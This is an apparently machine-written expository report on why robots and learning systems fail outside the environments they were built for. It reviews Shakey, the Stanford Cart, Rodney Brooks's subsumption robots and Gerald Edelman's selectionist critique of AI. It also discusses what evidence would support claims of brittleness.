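# Brittleness of Robots and Learning Systems Outside the Environments They Were Built For: The Critiques of Rodney Brooks and Gerald Edelman and the Evidence Since

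## What it means for a machine to be brittle outside its habitat

Brittleness, in robotics and artificial intelligence, is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ modestly from those a system was designed, tuned or trained for. The conditions it was built for are its habitat. Engineers have faced this problem since the first computer-controlled mobile robots of the late 1960s. In the 1980s and 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman made it central to a general criticism of AI, and each built machines meant to avoid it. Other researchers later made the same criticism of those machines, and then of robots that learn from data.

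### Shakey, the blocks world and the Stanford Cart

Shakey was a wheeled robot that a team at the Stanford Research Institute in California (now SRI International) worked on from 1966 to 1972. According to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, it was the first mobile robot able to perceive its surroundings and reason about them. It carried a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers, and a large stationary computer controlled it by radio. An operator typed in a goal, such as moving a block to a certain place. Vision programs turned the camera picture into statements in symbolic logic about which objects stood where, and a planning program called STRIPS used those statements to work out a sequence of actions that would reach the goal.

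The system depended heavily on the rooms. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, calls the robot's first environment "real, but contrived". The objects in it were boxes and wedges that the team had made for it and painted red, grey or white. Black would have given the camera more contrast than red, but the range-finder needed some reflected light, so the team used red instead. They chose floor tiles without detectable markings and ran a dark moulding along the foot of the walls. Evenly spaced fluorescent lamps and pale surfaces nearly eliminated shadows and kept the illumination in the computer room within a range of about two and a half to one.

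Each of these choices made the vision programs' task easier, as Brooks explained in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991). A robot that tracks its position by counting wheel turns gradually accumulates error. Shakey corrected this error by finding corners where two walls met the floor, which a very simple program could do because the dark baseboard stood out against the lighter floor. Blocks were few, so one seldom hid another. The SRI team was open about these simplifications. Its 1966 ground rules excluded extensive research on visual pattern recognition so that the effort could go into planning and control, and a later report called its first step towards general vision "very small indeed". Even in this environment, the robot was unreliable. Moravec recalled in *Shakey the robot* (1998) that it could form and carry out its plans "on a very good day", over a period of hours.

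Shakey's rooms were a large-scale version of the blocks world, a test bed of plain, flat-sided solids that AI researchers used at the time. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a program used a camera to analyse an arrangement of white wooden blocks against a black background, then used a robot arm to build a copy from spare blocks. Brooks judged that simple curved objects, rough texture or uncontrolled lighting would have made it fail. Its success nevertheless encouraged people to write programs for purely imaginary blocks, on the assumption that connecting the programs to the real world would not be very hard.

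Hans Moravec, who programmed the Stanford Cart at Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, wanted it to navigate by sight in most environments, including cluttered ones. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how it moved about a metre at a time, taking ten to fifteen minutes for each metre. At each stop, its camera slid along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out about thirty small patches in the middle picture that had strong contrast in more than one direction, as at a corner but not along a plain edge. It searched for the same patches in the other eight pictures and used the shift in each patch's position to calculate its distance. Then it planned a path around everything it had located, drove the Cart along it and took nine more pictures. It matched the old patches to the new ones to calculate how far the Cart had actually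 moved, which worked only if the patches had stayed still.

Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, reports three full runs of about 20 metres by a robot called the Cart. The two indoor runs were nearly perfect, although a fading battery and a busy computer cut one of them short. The outdoor run went badly. At almost every step the program underestimated how far the Cart had moved, so obstacles from early in the run appeared again in the wrong place on its map, and these duplicates blocked a path that was open. Moravec restarted the program to clear the map, and the Cart then drove into a cardboard icosahedron.

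Sunlight caused much of the trouble. The digitised pictures had only 64 levels of grey, too few to capture both white cardboard in direct sun and objects in deep shadow. The Cart was also so slow that shadows moved by up to half a metre between one set of pictures and the next, and the program tended to select shadow edges as landmarks because of their strong contrast. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, attributed the failure to the moving shadows alone, but Moravec blamed the harsh contrast at least as much.

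The program also had trouble indoors. It never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but about half the time it missed trees and rocks that Moravec had made out of clean white cardboard, because a blank cardboard face has no corners to track, unlike a chair. Moravec had to abandon two indoor runs for this reason, on a course almost identical to one that the Cart had handled well. When he stood a chair just ahead of the undetected cardboard tree, the run succeeded. Moravec remarked that his program did poorly in the only surroundings where Shakey could work. Since the plain room that suited Shakey was outside the Cart's habitat, it would be a mistake to rank environments from easy to hard and assume that a machine which copes with one will cope with everything easier.

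### The terms

In this report, a system's habitat is the set of environments for which it was designed, tuned or trained. Shakey's was a few nearly shadowless rooms of painted blocks. Brittleness is the sharp loss of performance defined at the outset, as when the Cart went from near-perfect indoor runs to a collision in the sun. Its opposite is graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance as conditions move away from the habitat. A delivery robot degrades gracefully if it drives a little slower with every centimetre of snow, but not if it runs perfectly on dry ground and stops at the first flakes. Telling the two apart requires tests under more than two conditions, because one test in the habitat and one far from it can show that performance fell but not whether it fell suddenly or gradually.

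Classical AI reasons over symbols and explicit models of the world that its designers wrote or chose. Shakey, with its logical statements and planner, is the standard robotic example. Brooks contrasted this approach with embodiment and situatedness, and his examples show that a system can have one without the other. An embodied system has a body with sensors and motors, through which it acts on the world and senses the results. A spray-painting robot of 1991 was embodied, since it corrected its movements for gravity, but it was not situated, because it went through a fixed routine without sensing the shape of the object it was painting. A situated system acts in an ongoing, changing world rather than on a description of one. An airline reservation system is situated because its answers change from moment to moment with its database, but it has no body and interacts with the world only through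 messages.

The remaining terms apply to machines that learn. A policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, for example from a camera picture of a crumpled towel to the next movement of two grippers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use, as when a policy trained on daytime pictures of kitchens has to run at night. The training data define a learned system's habitat, much as paint and lamps defined Shakey's. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation runs on a real robot. For example, a walking controller that never falls on a simulated floor may slip on a real wet one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot movements.

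Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, including work it was not specially prepared for. A system that could keep a company's accounts and then, without further training, learn the rules of a newly founded court would be a candidate. Brittleness matters to this definition because a system that failed whenever its task strayed a little from the familiar would not meet it. The definition covers only cognitive work, however, so it leaves open whether an AGI might still cope badly with physical conditions such as a wet floor.

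### Who criticised whom

The word "brittle" was already in use when Edelman adopted it. In 1988 Reeke and Edelman, in *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence*, credited John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others with the observation that AI programs tend to "crack" when pressed around the edges. The observation concerned programs without bodies, such as MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis. If asked something slightly outside its domain, such a program was likely to give a quite wrong answer that followed logically from its rules but looked arbitrary to anyone with common sense. Reeke and Edelman blamed the way the programs were built. Designers chose how to represent the problem before the program started work, but Reeke and Edelman thought finding a representation was the part that required intelligence. They proposed instead simulated nervous systems that form their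 own categories from an unlabelled world.

Brooks made a similar complaint from engineering. He argued that Shakey and the MIT block-copier had shown less than people thought, because their programs were never seriously tested outside carefully controlled conditions. Both relied on a complete internal model of the world. Brooks held that no robot could obtain such a model in realistic surroundings, or needed one to act competently. His alternative was the subsumption architecture, a stack of simple processes running from sensors to motors.

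The two criticisms overlap, but a machine can pass one and fail the other. The parts of a subsumption robot exchange small numbers, and Brooks explains that the meaning of these numbers depends on how the designer built the sender and the receiver. By Edelman's standard, the designer is still supplying the categories. Edelman's Darwin III would have had trouble meeting Brooks's standard. Clancey (1993), in *The Biology of Consciousness*, a review of Edelman's work, notes that Darwin III had a simulated arm in a simulated environment, and that a separate system, NOMAD, was the version with a robot body. Reeke and Edelman had also prepared Darwin III to some extent. They gave it no specific information about the objects it would meet, but acknowledged that their choice of feature detectors implied something about those objects, for instance that they would be line drawings.

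Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, granted that a creature without concepts can cope with fairly sophisticated environments if its perception is tuned to the properties that matter for its task, but argued that there is a limit to what it can do. Such tuning is itself a kind of preparation for a habitat. Oren Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposes studying complete agents in operating systems and databases, which it treats as real environments.

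### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Brooks and Edelman combined three claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that machines perform worse outside their habitat. The second is that this happens because designers did the hard part of perception in advance. The third is a prediction that this kind of research will not produce general intelligence soon.

To support the descriptive claim, a test needs a baseline inside the habitat, a measured change in conditions and a measured loss of performance. People most often leave out the baseline. Suppose one robot succeeds in 90 per cent of trials in its habitat and 30 per cent outside it, while another succeeds in 40 per cent inside and the same 30 per cent outside. The first has lost two thirds of its performance and the second a quarter. Only the first is a good example of brittleness, because the second already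 performed poorly in its habitat. The change in conditions also needs a measure, such as the light level, the number of unfamiliar objects or how far someone moved the camera. Without one, nobody can tell whether the departure from the habitat was modest.

By this standard, the Cart is weak evidence and Shakey is hardly evidence at all. Moravec had a baseline and a loss of performance, but only one full outdoor run, in which glare, deep shadow and moving landmarks occurred together. The two indoor runs that succeeded because of a chair are closer to an experiment, since little else changed. The reports on Shakey document the preparation thoroughly, but no one measured how the robot would do in an ordinary office. It would very plausibly have failed there, but that is an inference from its design. Brooks complained that robotics and AI advanced by demonstrations, with no control experiment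 and very little quantitative data. The complaint was fair, and it applies equally to demonstrations of his own robots.

The explanatory claim requires more evidence, because performance can fall for many reasons, such as a poor camera, a slow computer or a programming error. A comparison that varied the supposed cause and held the rest fixed would separate these possibilities. For example, two robots with the same body could be tested in the same altered room, one using features its designers chose and the other using features it had learned. If performance fell equally in both, the designers' choice of features could not explain the loss.

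The Cart shows how easily the diagnosis can be wrong. Its program roughly predicted each movement from its motor commands, but did not use the prediction when discarding false matches between pictures. When Moravec added the prediction to that step and ran the program on the recorded outdoor pictures, almost all the position errors disappeared. He wrote that in retrospect one might regard the fault as a trivial bug. This counts against treating the outdoor run as proof that a robot cannot navigate by building a model of the world. Moravec's design was still partly at fault, because his definition of a good landmark admitted the edges of shadows. He also never tried the repair on a moving Cart.

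No single trial can settle the prediction, because it concerns a method and sets no date. Brooks expected a ten-year project to write down common knowledge by hand to keep running into the same trouble until the system had some form of embodiment, and Reeke and Edelman suspected that AI's difficulties were fundamental and not merely practical. Testing the prediction requires repeating the same measurements of baseline, change and loss over years as the method improves. If the loss shrinks steadily, the prediction weakens, even if every machine on the market is still somewhat brittle. Unlike the other two claims, the prediction also depends on the premise that general intelligence requires the kind of perception and action at which robots fail, which Etzioni denied.

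The scope of the prediction depends on the words "of this kind". Reeke and Edelman meant them to cover more than hand-written symbols and rules. They made the same criticism of the neural networks of the 1980s, which in their view still took objects and categories as given. If the words covered only hand-written symbols and rules, the success of some other method would not count against the prediction.

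## Brooks's argument and what his robots demonstrated

Brooks made his fullest case against classical AI in *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), an essay he had largely written by 1987, when his group at MIT had been building mobile robots for about three years. The essay offers an explanation of why AI programs were brittle and proposes a method for building less brittle machines, with the robots as evidence for the method.

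### Why Brooks blamed abstraction

Brooks illustrated his argument with a standard planning puzzle in which a hungry person sitting on a chair sees a banana hanging from the ceiling, just out of reach. Researchers typed in symbols for the person, the chair and the banana rather than giving the program a photograph. They added a few facts, such as that a person can stand on a chair, and the program searched for a sequence of actions that led to the banana. Brooks argued that the researchers had already done the hard part themselves. Real chairs differ in size, shape, strength and covering, and no vision program of the time could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary picture. Brooks took abstraction, which means picking out the few things in a scene that bear on a problem, to be the essence of intelligence, and if people do it, the program has little left to do but search.

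Brooks used MYCIN, a medical expert system, to connect this arrangement with brittleness. MYCIN was good at diagnosing bacterial infections but had no model of what a living body is or what can plausibly happen to one. According to Brooks, if a user told it that a patient's aorta had ruptured and that the patient was losing a pint of blood a minute, it would look for a bacterial cause. A doctor who turns to an infection program has already ruled out a ruptured aorta, so the program does well as long as doctors choose suitable cases for it. Brooks cited no run of this case, but one would expect this result from rules that cover only infections.

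Classical AI's planning programs start from symbols rather than camera pictures. Brooks gave two reasons to doubt that this was the kind of simplification all sciences make, which vision researchers could one day make good with a component that turns pictures into the expected symbols. Both rely on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term Merkwelt, meaning the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. First, every species has its own Merkwelt, and so does every design of robot. A robot with twelve sonars receives only twelve distances, so a planner written for a world of chairs may be useless to it. Second, researchers find their symbols by introspection, which is a poor guide to perception. Most people never notice the large blind spot in their field of view. "Chair" and "banana" may belong to the code in which people describe scenes to one another, and the brain may use something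 quite different to control action.

Brooks (1990) noted in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that a description also has to suit the task. A description of boxes, bananas and which objects are above which is enough for reaching the bananas, but not for knowing whether they are rotten.

Brooks concluded from this that researchers should test a robot from the start in the world where it will have to work. Suppose a team starts in a room with matt walls, square corners and coloured blocks, and plans to move to an ordinary office later. One engineer writes an edge-finder that happens to work only on matt walls. Another writes a path planner that needs the clean edges it produces, and a third sets the robot's speed to match the planner. None of them has written down an assumption about paint, but all three components now depend on matt walls. Brooks warned that a team in this position would find,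 slowly and painfully, that it had to rebuild every part of the system and perhaps rethink the whole design.

The warning is convincing, and it applies to ordinary offices as well as artificial rooms. An office also has unusual properties, such as flat floors, upright walls and doorways of similar width, and a team that tests only there can come to rely on them without noticing. Ian Horswill, a member of Brooks's laboratory, later spelled out some of these dependencies for his robot Polly.

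Brooks proposed instead to build complete robots of very modest ability, test each one thoroughly among people, and then add one ability at a time. He thought the history of life supported this order. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and less than half a billion more to get from insects to people, which suggested to him that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can move and react.

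### Allen's three layers

Allen, the first of the robots, had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse, and an odometer that estimated its movement from how far its wheels turned. Its control program ran on a separate computer and consisted of finite state machines, simple processes with a few possible states each that change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks arranged them in three layers, following his rule that each layer had to work before he added the next.

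The first layer avoids obstacles. It treats every sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance. If sonar number *i* points in the direction **u**ᵢ and measures a distance *r*ᵢ, the total push is

**F** = −(**u**₁/*r*₁² + **u**₂/*r*₂² + … + **u**₁₂/*r*₁₂²)

Suppose, for illustration, that Allen is in the middle of a round room, three metres from the wall on every side. The twelve pushes cancel, and the robot stays where it is. Then a person comes within half a metre of one sonar. That sonar contributes a push of 1/0.5², or 4, while the one opposite contributes 1/3², or about 0.11. The difference of about 3.9 is above the threshold for moving, so the robot turns and drives directly away from the person. A separate reflex stops the robot whenever it is moving forward and something is right in front of it.

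The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, it generates a random heading, adds it to the push from the obstacles, and sends the sum to the motors in place of the first layer's result. The third layer makes the robot explore. It uses the sonars to look for a distant open place and generates a heading towards it. This heading is also added to the push from the obstacles, so the robot does not follow it exactly. The explore layer uses the odometer to track where the robot has actually gone and sends corrections.

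Newer layers take control through two kinds of connection to the wires of older ones. Inhibition blocks the messages on a wire. Suppression also replaces them with the newer layer's messages. Both wear off quickly. In the version Brooks described in 1990, each lasted two ticks of a clock that ran at about 25 ticks a second on most of the robots. A newer layer therefore had to keep sending messages, or the older layer would regain control in less than a tenth of a second.

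Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor when a person steps into its path. The forward sonars measure a short distance, and the halt reflex stops the wheels without waiting for the explore layer. The same short reading adds a large backward push to the sum, which now points away from the person or off to one side, and the robot moves that way. The odometer registers the detour, and the explore layer sends a corrected heading. Once the person has gone, the robot continues towards the far end. The program doesn't represent people or predict where they will go, and Allen would have reacted the same way to a large box on wheels.

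In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks judged that Allen performed better than the Stanford Cart on comparable tasks and with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors. It is hard to know how much weight this deserves, because the Cart had to work out distances from pictures, whereas Allen's sonar measured them directly. A fair test would have run both control programs on the same robot with the same sensors. Allen does show that a machine can stay out of people's way without a map of the room. So do Tom and Jerry, two toy cars whose entire three-layer program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

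### Why layers might degrade gracefully

Brooks required his robots to degrade gracefully, and he expected layered robots to do so because each layer takes from the sensors only the few properties of the world that it needs. If a robot relies on one central model for everything it does, a change that spoils the model disrupts all of its behavior. In a layered robot, a change will probably disable some layers and leave others working, and more layers will fail as the world becomes stranger. For instance, in a room too cluttered for Allen's explore layer to find a distant open place, the robot should still wander and avoid collisions.

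The wiring partly supports this prediction, because an older layer regains control when a newer one stops sending messages. It offers much less protection if the newer layer keeps sending wrong messages. Brooks pointed out in 1991 that an angled surface can reflect a sonar pulse like a mirror, so the robot measures the distance to some other object. If that object is farther away, the explore layer might mistake a wall for open space and keep steering towards it. The avoid layer uses the same sonars, so the false reading would also weaken its push away from the wall.

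The prediction therefore depends on the layers failing separately. Suppose a change in conditions has a one-in-five chance of disabling each of three layers. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together less than one time in a hundred (0.2³ = 0.008). If the layers fail only because the change disables a sensor they all share, they fail together one time in five. The effect also depends on which layer fails, because higher layers rely on lower ones. Brooks's explore layers did nothing to prevent collisions because their designer knew that the avoid layer would. A robot that loses its explore layer is aimless but still avoids collisions, whereas one that loses its avoid layer will drive into things.

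The best illustration of graceful degradation in Brooks's accounts comes from a less famous experiment in which a robot followed moving objects by sight. One vision program tracked a single blob in the picture and often lost it. The other detected motion and produced many false alarms, especially when the robot itself was moving. The control program switched to whichever was working at the time, and the robot followed a black rubbish bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo, a blue toy car on a blue floor and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. The test varied both objects and backgrounds, and the last two cases are hard for a program that looks for contrast. Brooks described the tracking as reliable but gave no success rates, so one cannot tell whether the robot followed the grey notebook as reliably as the flamingo.

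### Herbert, Genghis and Toto

Herbert had a much harder task. It was supposed to wander around an office area, find an empty drinks can and bring it back to where the robot had started. Jonathan Connell, one of Brooks's doctoral students, programmed it for his thesis, *A colony architecture for an artificial creature* (Connell, 1989). Herbert carried 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors to detect nearby obstacles, an arm, and a laser system that produced a coarse depth picture once a second, with a range of about 12 feet.

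Connell's modules sent no messages to one another and stored nothing for longer than three seconds. They coordinated through the robot's effects on the world. When the laser program detected something shaped like a can, it drove the robot until the arm faced the object. The arm modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning. The arm's own sensors guided its two fingers to either side of the can, the can broke an infrared beam between them, and the hand closed. If a person put a can between the fingers, the hand closed on that one too and the arm drew back. The arm could find cans on many cluttered desks because no step relied on a stored plan that an unexpected object could upset.

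Herbert's results were modest. Brooks reported that it found cans in tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours, but completed the whole job, from setting out to returning with a can, only once. Its chips worked loose from their sockets at least once every 15 minutes on average.

Loose chips have nothing to do with the control architecture, so the lack of further complete runs is not evidence against it, but it does leave a gap in the evidence. A task with four independent stages that each worked nine times in ten would succeed only about two times in three. Brooks gave no failure counts for the separate stages either, so even this rough calculation is impossible for Herbert.

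Herbert's method of finding its way home suggests how a robot can come to depend on a particular building. It followed one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when it held a can, such as turning left after going south through a door. The rules needed a compass, and Brooks's *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* reports that Connell found his robot's compass showed north in different directions in different parts of its work area. The readings at any one place stayed the same over time, so the errors would do little harm to a robot whose programmer had tested its rules there. In a building with different magnetic errors, the same rules might well have sent the robot the wrong way, although Brooks did not report that anyone tried this.

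Genghis was a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long that weighed a kilogram. A network of 57 finite state machines controlled it, with no central plan for moving its body or even a single leg. Brooks first made it stand up, then walk without using its sensors. Further layers of control used the forces on the legs to adapt to rough ground and lift the feet over obstacles, and later ones used whiskers and a tilt sensor. It could also follow a person by body heat. Brooks credited the distributed control for its robustness on rough terrain, but *Elephants Don't Play Chess* doesn't give the height of the obstacles or the number of falls, and it doesn't compare Genghis with a centrally controlled robot that had the same legs.

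Pattie Maes and Brooks gave each leg of an early six-legged robot a rule for learning when to step, using a switch on the robot's belly that signalled when the body had dropped to the ground. After about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two in total, the robot stopped flailing and began to walk steadily, with three feet on the ground while the other three moved. The designers had written the stepping movements in advance, so the robot learned only how to coordinate them.

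Toto, a wheeled robot that Maja Matarić programmed, built maps, which many people thought a subsumption robot could not do. It wandered along walls and corridors using twelve sonars and a compass. Each time it recognised a new landmark, such as a stretch of clear wall, an unused group of finite state machines began to represent that landmark and linked to the groups for neighbouring ones. When someone pressed a button for a destination, a signal spread through these links from the destination's group, adding up the length of the path. The signal gave the group for Toto's current position the direction of the shortest route, but no part of the program ever held the whole route.

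Matarić also improved Toto in stages. She first added expectations about which landmark should come next, so the robot could recover after getting lost, and then a rough estimate of position, which made it less likely to confuse similar places. Brooks reported that she made each improvement by adding to the existing network. This is good evidence for his claim that designers can build such robots up piece by piece, at least for one robot in an office. It provides less support for his view that the method could extend to human-level intelligence.

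### What the demonstrations left unmeasured

In 1991 Brooks listed changes that should make no difference to his robots: visitors or cleaners walking through, rearranged furniture, different lighting, and sensors and motors that had drifted out of calibration. The robots did cope with some of these changes during many hours among people who had nothing to do with the research, which was a real advance on Shakey. A researcher could have measured the effect of each change by counting collisions, or cans collected, before and after it, but Brooks's surveys contain no such counts. They therefore cannot show whether the robots degraded gracefully as conditions changed.

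Almost all of the robots ran indoors, in and around one laboratory. Brooks said this gave him some confidence that the approach would work outdoors once the processing for certain sensors had changed, but he offered no outdoor results. In a footnote he admitted that the group had slightly relaxed his rule against special environments by building an artificial lunar surface for its prototype planetary rovers. In another he conceded that researchers can simplify a robot's surroundings and unknowingly deceive themselves.

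Brooks wrote that people at his talks often bet that his robot would do the wrong thing if they changed its environment in some particular way. He considered this a symptom of "puzzlitis", the habit of proving that a program is general by finding the most obscure case it can handle. He argued that such cases rarely come up in practice, and that a robot that has to handle them all becomes more complex and therefore less robust.

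This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether Herbert can collect cans on a trampoline, but it leaves open whether Herbert can collect them in the building next door. The changes on Brooks's own list are ordinary, and a researcher could have tested for them without making the robot more complicated.

Another robot of the period, Flakey, makes it harder to credit subsumption in particular. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling ran it at SRI in unaltered offices close to where Shakey's special rooms had been. They described the robot's goals and its relation to the world in a formal symbolic language, then used a program to convert the description in advance into a network of logic gates. Flakey therefore reacted quickly without manipulating symbols as it moved. Its success outside special rooms suggests that fast, direct links between sensors and motors were what mattered, and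 that designers could build such links with or without using symbolic representations in the design.

Brooks was often candid about how far his group had got. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, he wrote that it had run at most three layers on a physical robot, although it had run six in simulation. The group had also built a small network that could learn in isolation but had not yet connected it to a robot, and he acknowledged that he had criticised other researchers for the same thing. Four years later, Brooks distinguished four kinds of learning that a behaviour-based robot might need. His robots had managed three of them: learning maps, calibrating sensors and motors, and learning how existing behaviours should interact. They had not managed the fourth, learning new behaviours, and an attempt to produce some by simulated evolution had failed.

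That failure matters for brittleness because a robot that cannot acquire new behaviours can adjust to a changed world only within the limits of what its designer has provided. If it meets stairs and has no behaviour for them, someone has to write one.

### Objections and replies

David Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's essay. Kirsh used doorways to illustrate the simple cues a well-tuned robot can rely on. If all the doors in a building have square corners, a robot may be able to recognise them from two corners in the right relation to each other. This works as long as the robot stays upright and the building has no other kind of door.

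Kirsh's objection about learning concerned the same kind of cue. If a robot grasps cola cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circular surface, its skill will not transfer to coffee cups, because the two share almost none of these small features. A robot that represented both as graspable containers could recognize the similarity. Herbert was somewhat more general than Kirsh's imaginary robot, because its hand would close on anything that broke the infrared beam. But its laser program searched for shapes like cans, and Brooks's accounts mention no trials with cups.

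Kirsh also described tasks for which the immediate surroundings do not contain enough information. Someone making tea, for example, has to work out how many cups the guests will need and whether the loaded tray will stay steady on the way to the parlour. The same is true of following advice, anticipating what other people will do and preparing for future dangers. He was especially doubtful about recovery from failure, because the same failure can have different causes that need different remedies. A robot that always falls back on a simpler behaviour will therefore often do the wrong thing. This kind of graceful degradation may keep a robot safe in unfamiliar conditions, but it does not complete the task.

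In 1991 Brooks replied to critics in general that they had misread him and that he had never ruled out every kind of representation. He rejected central models, explicit goals and symbols that a program moves around and combines, but he allowed individual layers to hold partial models suited to their own tasks. His main example, Toto, had a map, expected certain landmarks and could find its way to places it could not currently sense, all without a central model. Toto's ability to reach places out of sight answers part of Kirsh's case, but it could not take advice about the route from a passer-by or work out why a door that was usually open had been shut.

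The reply also makes the title of Brooks's essay somewhat misleading. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concluded that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that their distinguishing feature is the rejection of central control. If that is right, the robots' successes are evidence for decentralised control but provide little evidence about whether intelligence can do without representation.

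Etzioni's case for software environments in *Intelligence without Robots* was partly practical: researchers can build software agents and experiment on them systematically with comparatively little cost, effort or expertise. This would have helped supply the missing measurements, because a program that manages files can run a thousand times overnight under slightly different conditions, without chips working loose. From Brooks's point of view, however, people have already done the abstraction in an operating system, where each file comes with a name, a size and an owner. Experiments there can measure brittleness in planning, but not in turning raw sensor readings into something useful. Brooks also made the separate claim that reasoning itself must rest on a body.

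A practical objection was that the approach would be hard to extend to many behaviours. In 1990 Brooks listed combining more than about a dozen among the problems it still had to solve. Each new behaviour can interfere with every existing one, so the number of pairs that might conflict rises from three with three behaviours to 105 with fifteen. Brooks's group responded with ways of switching whole sets of behaviours on and off, and with a signalling system modelled on lobster hormones. Other roboticists kept the fast reactive layers and put a conventional planner on top. Brooks thought these hybrids only postponed the planner's difficulties.

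Joanna Bryson, who completed a doctorate at MIT in 2001 on the design of such agents, thought the obstacle to more complex behaviour-based systems was an engineering problem. People had to write the behaviours by hand and decide which should take priority in every situation, and the second task became unmanageable. She proposed keeping the separate modules, giving each one a memory suited to what it had to learn, and choosing between them with an explicit hierarchical plan that a designer could read and revise. This restored some of the central organisation that Brooks had removed. If a robot needs another behaviour for each new kind of surroundings, the difficulty of adding behaviours limits the range of places where it can work.

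Brooks returned to the question in 1997 in *From Earwigs to Humans*, whose title echoes Kirsh's. He wrote that behaviour-based robotics had so far mostly imitated how insects move and navigate, and had done very little with handling objects. He still thought the approach could lead to human-level intelligence, but he no longer expected to get there simply by adding layers to artificial insects. By then his group had turned to Cog, a robot with a humanlike upper body.

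## Edelman's argument and the experiments with his Darwin machines

Brooks's robots could not acquire new behaviours, so someone had to write one for each new kind of surroundings. Gerald Edelman wanted machines that would form their own categories and habits from experience. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the immune system, which gave him a model of how a system can cope with something entirely new. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies before it encounters a microbe, and the cells whose antibodies fit the microbe well then multiply. Edelman thought brains deal with unfamiliar objects in much the same way.

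### The unlabelled world

Edelman (1993) accepted in *Neural Darwinism* that the world obeys the laws of physics but denied that it comes divided into objects and events in only one way. An animal has to inherit or create criteria for dividing the world up, and the right criteria depend on how it lives. A fallen log may be an obstacle to a horse and a home to a beetle, and the light reflected from the log does not determine which it is.

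As Reeke and Edelman reconstructed it in 1988, the standard argument for AI starts from the opposite assumption, that objects and events exist and sensors gather information about them. Once someone has encoded this information in symbols, any general-purpose computer can manipulate it by following formal rules. The brain is therefore a kind of computer, at least in the respects that matter for intelligence. Reeke and Edelman thought the first step was mistaken. If the information is already out there, it only has to be encoded, and the programmer does that.

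The programmer also has to define every category the program will meet, specify an action for every combination of inputs, and provide something to interpret the output, which is only a string of symbols. Reeke and Edelman added that brains evolved without a programmer, so anyone who thinks brains run programs has to explain where the programs came from.

The need to list categories and actions in advance leads to brittleness. A program that handles parcels at a reception desk, for example, needs a rule for ordinary parcels, an exception for those too large for the shelf, and an exception to that exception for large parcels that contain medicine when the recipient is away. Reeke and Edelman argued that the exceptions to exceptions never run out, even in a routine situation. They tentatively compared this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually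 stop or run forever. In their view, the only way to find out which responses a system needs is to expose it to the world and let it run.

The comparison is only suggestive, because a theorem about programs proves nothing about reception desks. The conclusion is still plausible for hand-written rules, but it does not favour Edelman's remedy over others, because any method that learns from examples spares the programmer from listing every case. Reeke and Edelman rejected the main alternative of the time, neural networks trained by imposing the desired output, largely because brains do not work that way. For example, nobody can impose a brain's motor output from outside, and a brain cannot freeze its input while it settles into a stable state. These are good reasons to doubt that such networks model the brain accurately, but they do not show that the networks would be brittle.

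Edelman's tone was harsher in the postscript to his 1992 book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*. According to Clancey, Edelman called cognitive programs "axiomatic systems" because everything they can represent derives from symbols and rules the designer put in at the start. He also said most AI researchers and cognitive scientists had fallen for an "intellectual swindle".

Clancey replied that Edelman treated a field of competing theories as a single dogma. Edelman also wrote as if "the computer" were itself a theory of thought, and denied that his own simulated creatures could meaningfully be called computers, although one of them ran on a supercomputer. Clancey thought the useful distinction was between ways of organising a machine. That distinction makes Edelman's criticism easier to test, because researchers can check whether machines organised as he proposed are less brittle than others,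 whatever hardware they run on.

### Selection, degeneracy, re-entry and value

Selection means picking from existing variants rather than building something to a specification. In Edelman's theory, which he called neural Darwinism or the theory of neuronal group selection, it happens twice. While the brain is growing, cells divide, move, stick together and die in ways that the genes only partly determine, so even genetically identical animals have different fine wiring. This produces a large stock of small circuits, each made up of perhaps 50 to 10,000 neurons and responsive to slightly different patterns. Later, experience strengthens connections in the circuits that contributed to useful behaviour and weakens others, without changing the wiring itself much. Selection depends on the kind of variation that an engineer would treat as manufacturing faults in copies of a machine.

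Degeneracy means that structurally different circuits can do the same job. Reeke and Edelman argued that a brain needs this in order to respond to novelty, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose each circuit has a probability *p* of responding to an arbitrary new pattern, independently of the others. With *N* circuits, the probability that at least one responds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If a brain has 1,000 circuits and each responds to one pattern in 10,000, the brain will miss more than 90 per cent of new patterns. If each circuit responds to one in 100, the brain will miss almost none, and about ten circuits will respond to each pattern. If each responds to half of all patterns, the brain risks confusing patterns that differ in important ways. The circuits therefore need to be moderately selective, and because several then respond to each pattern, losing one does little harm.

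This protection is limited because the calculation assumes that every new pattern is of a kind the circuits can detect. If a machine's circuits receive only black-and-white outlines, adding more such circuits will never let it recognise a colour.

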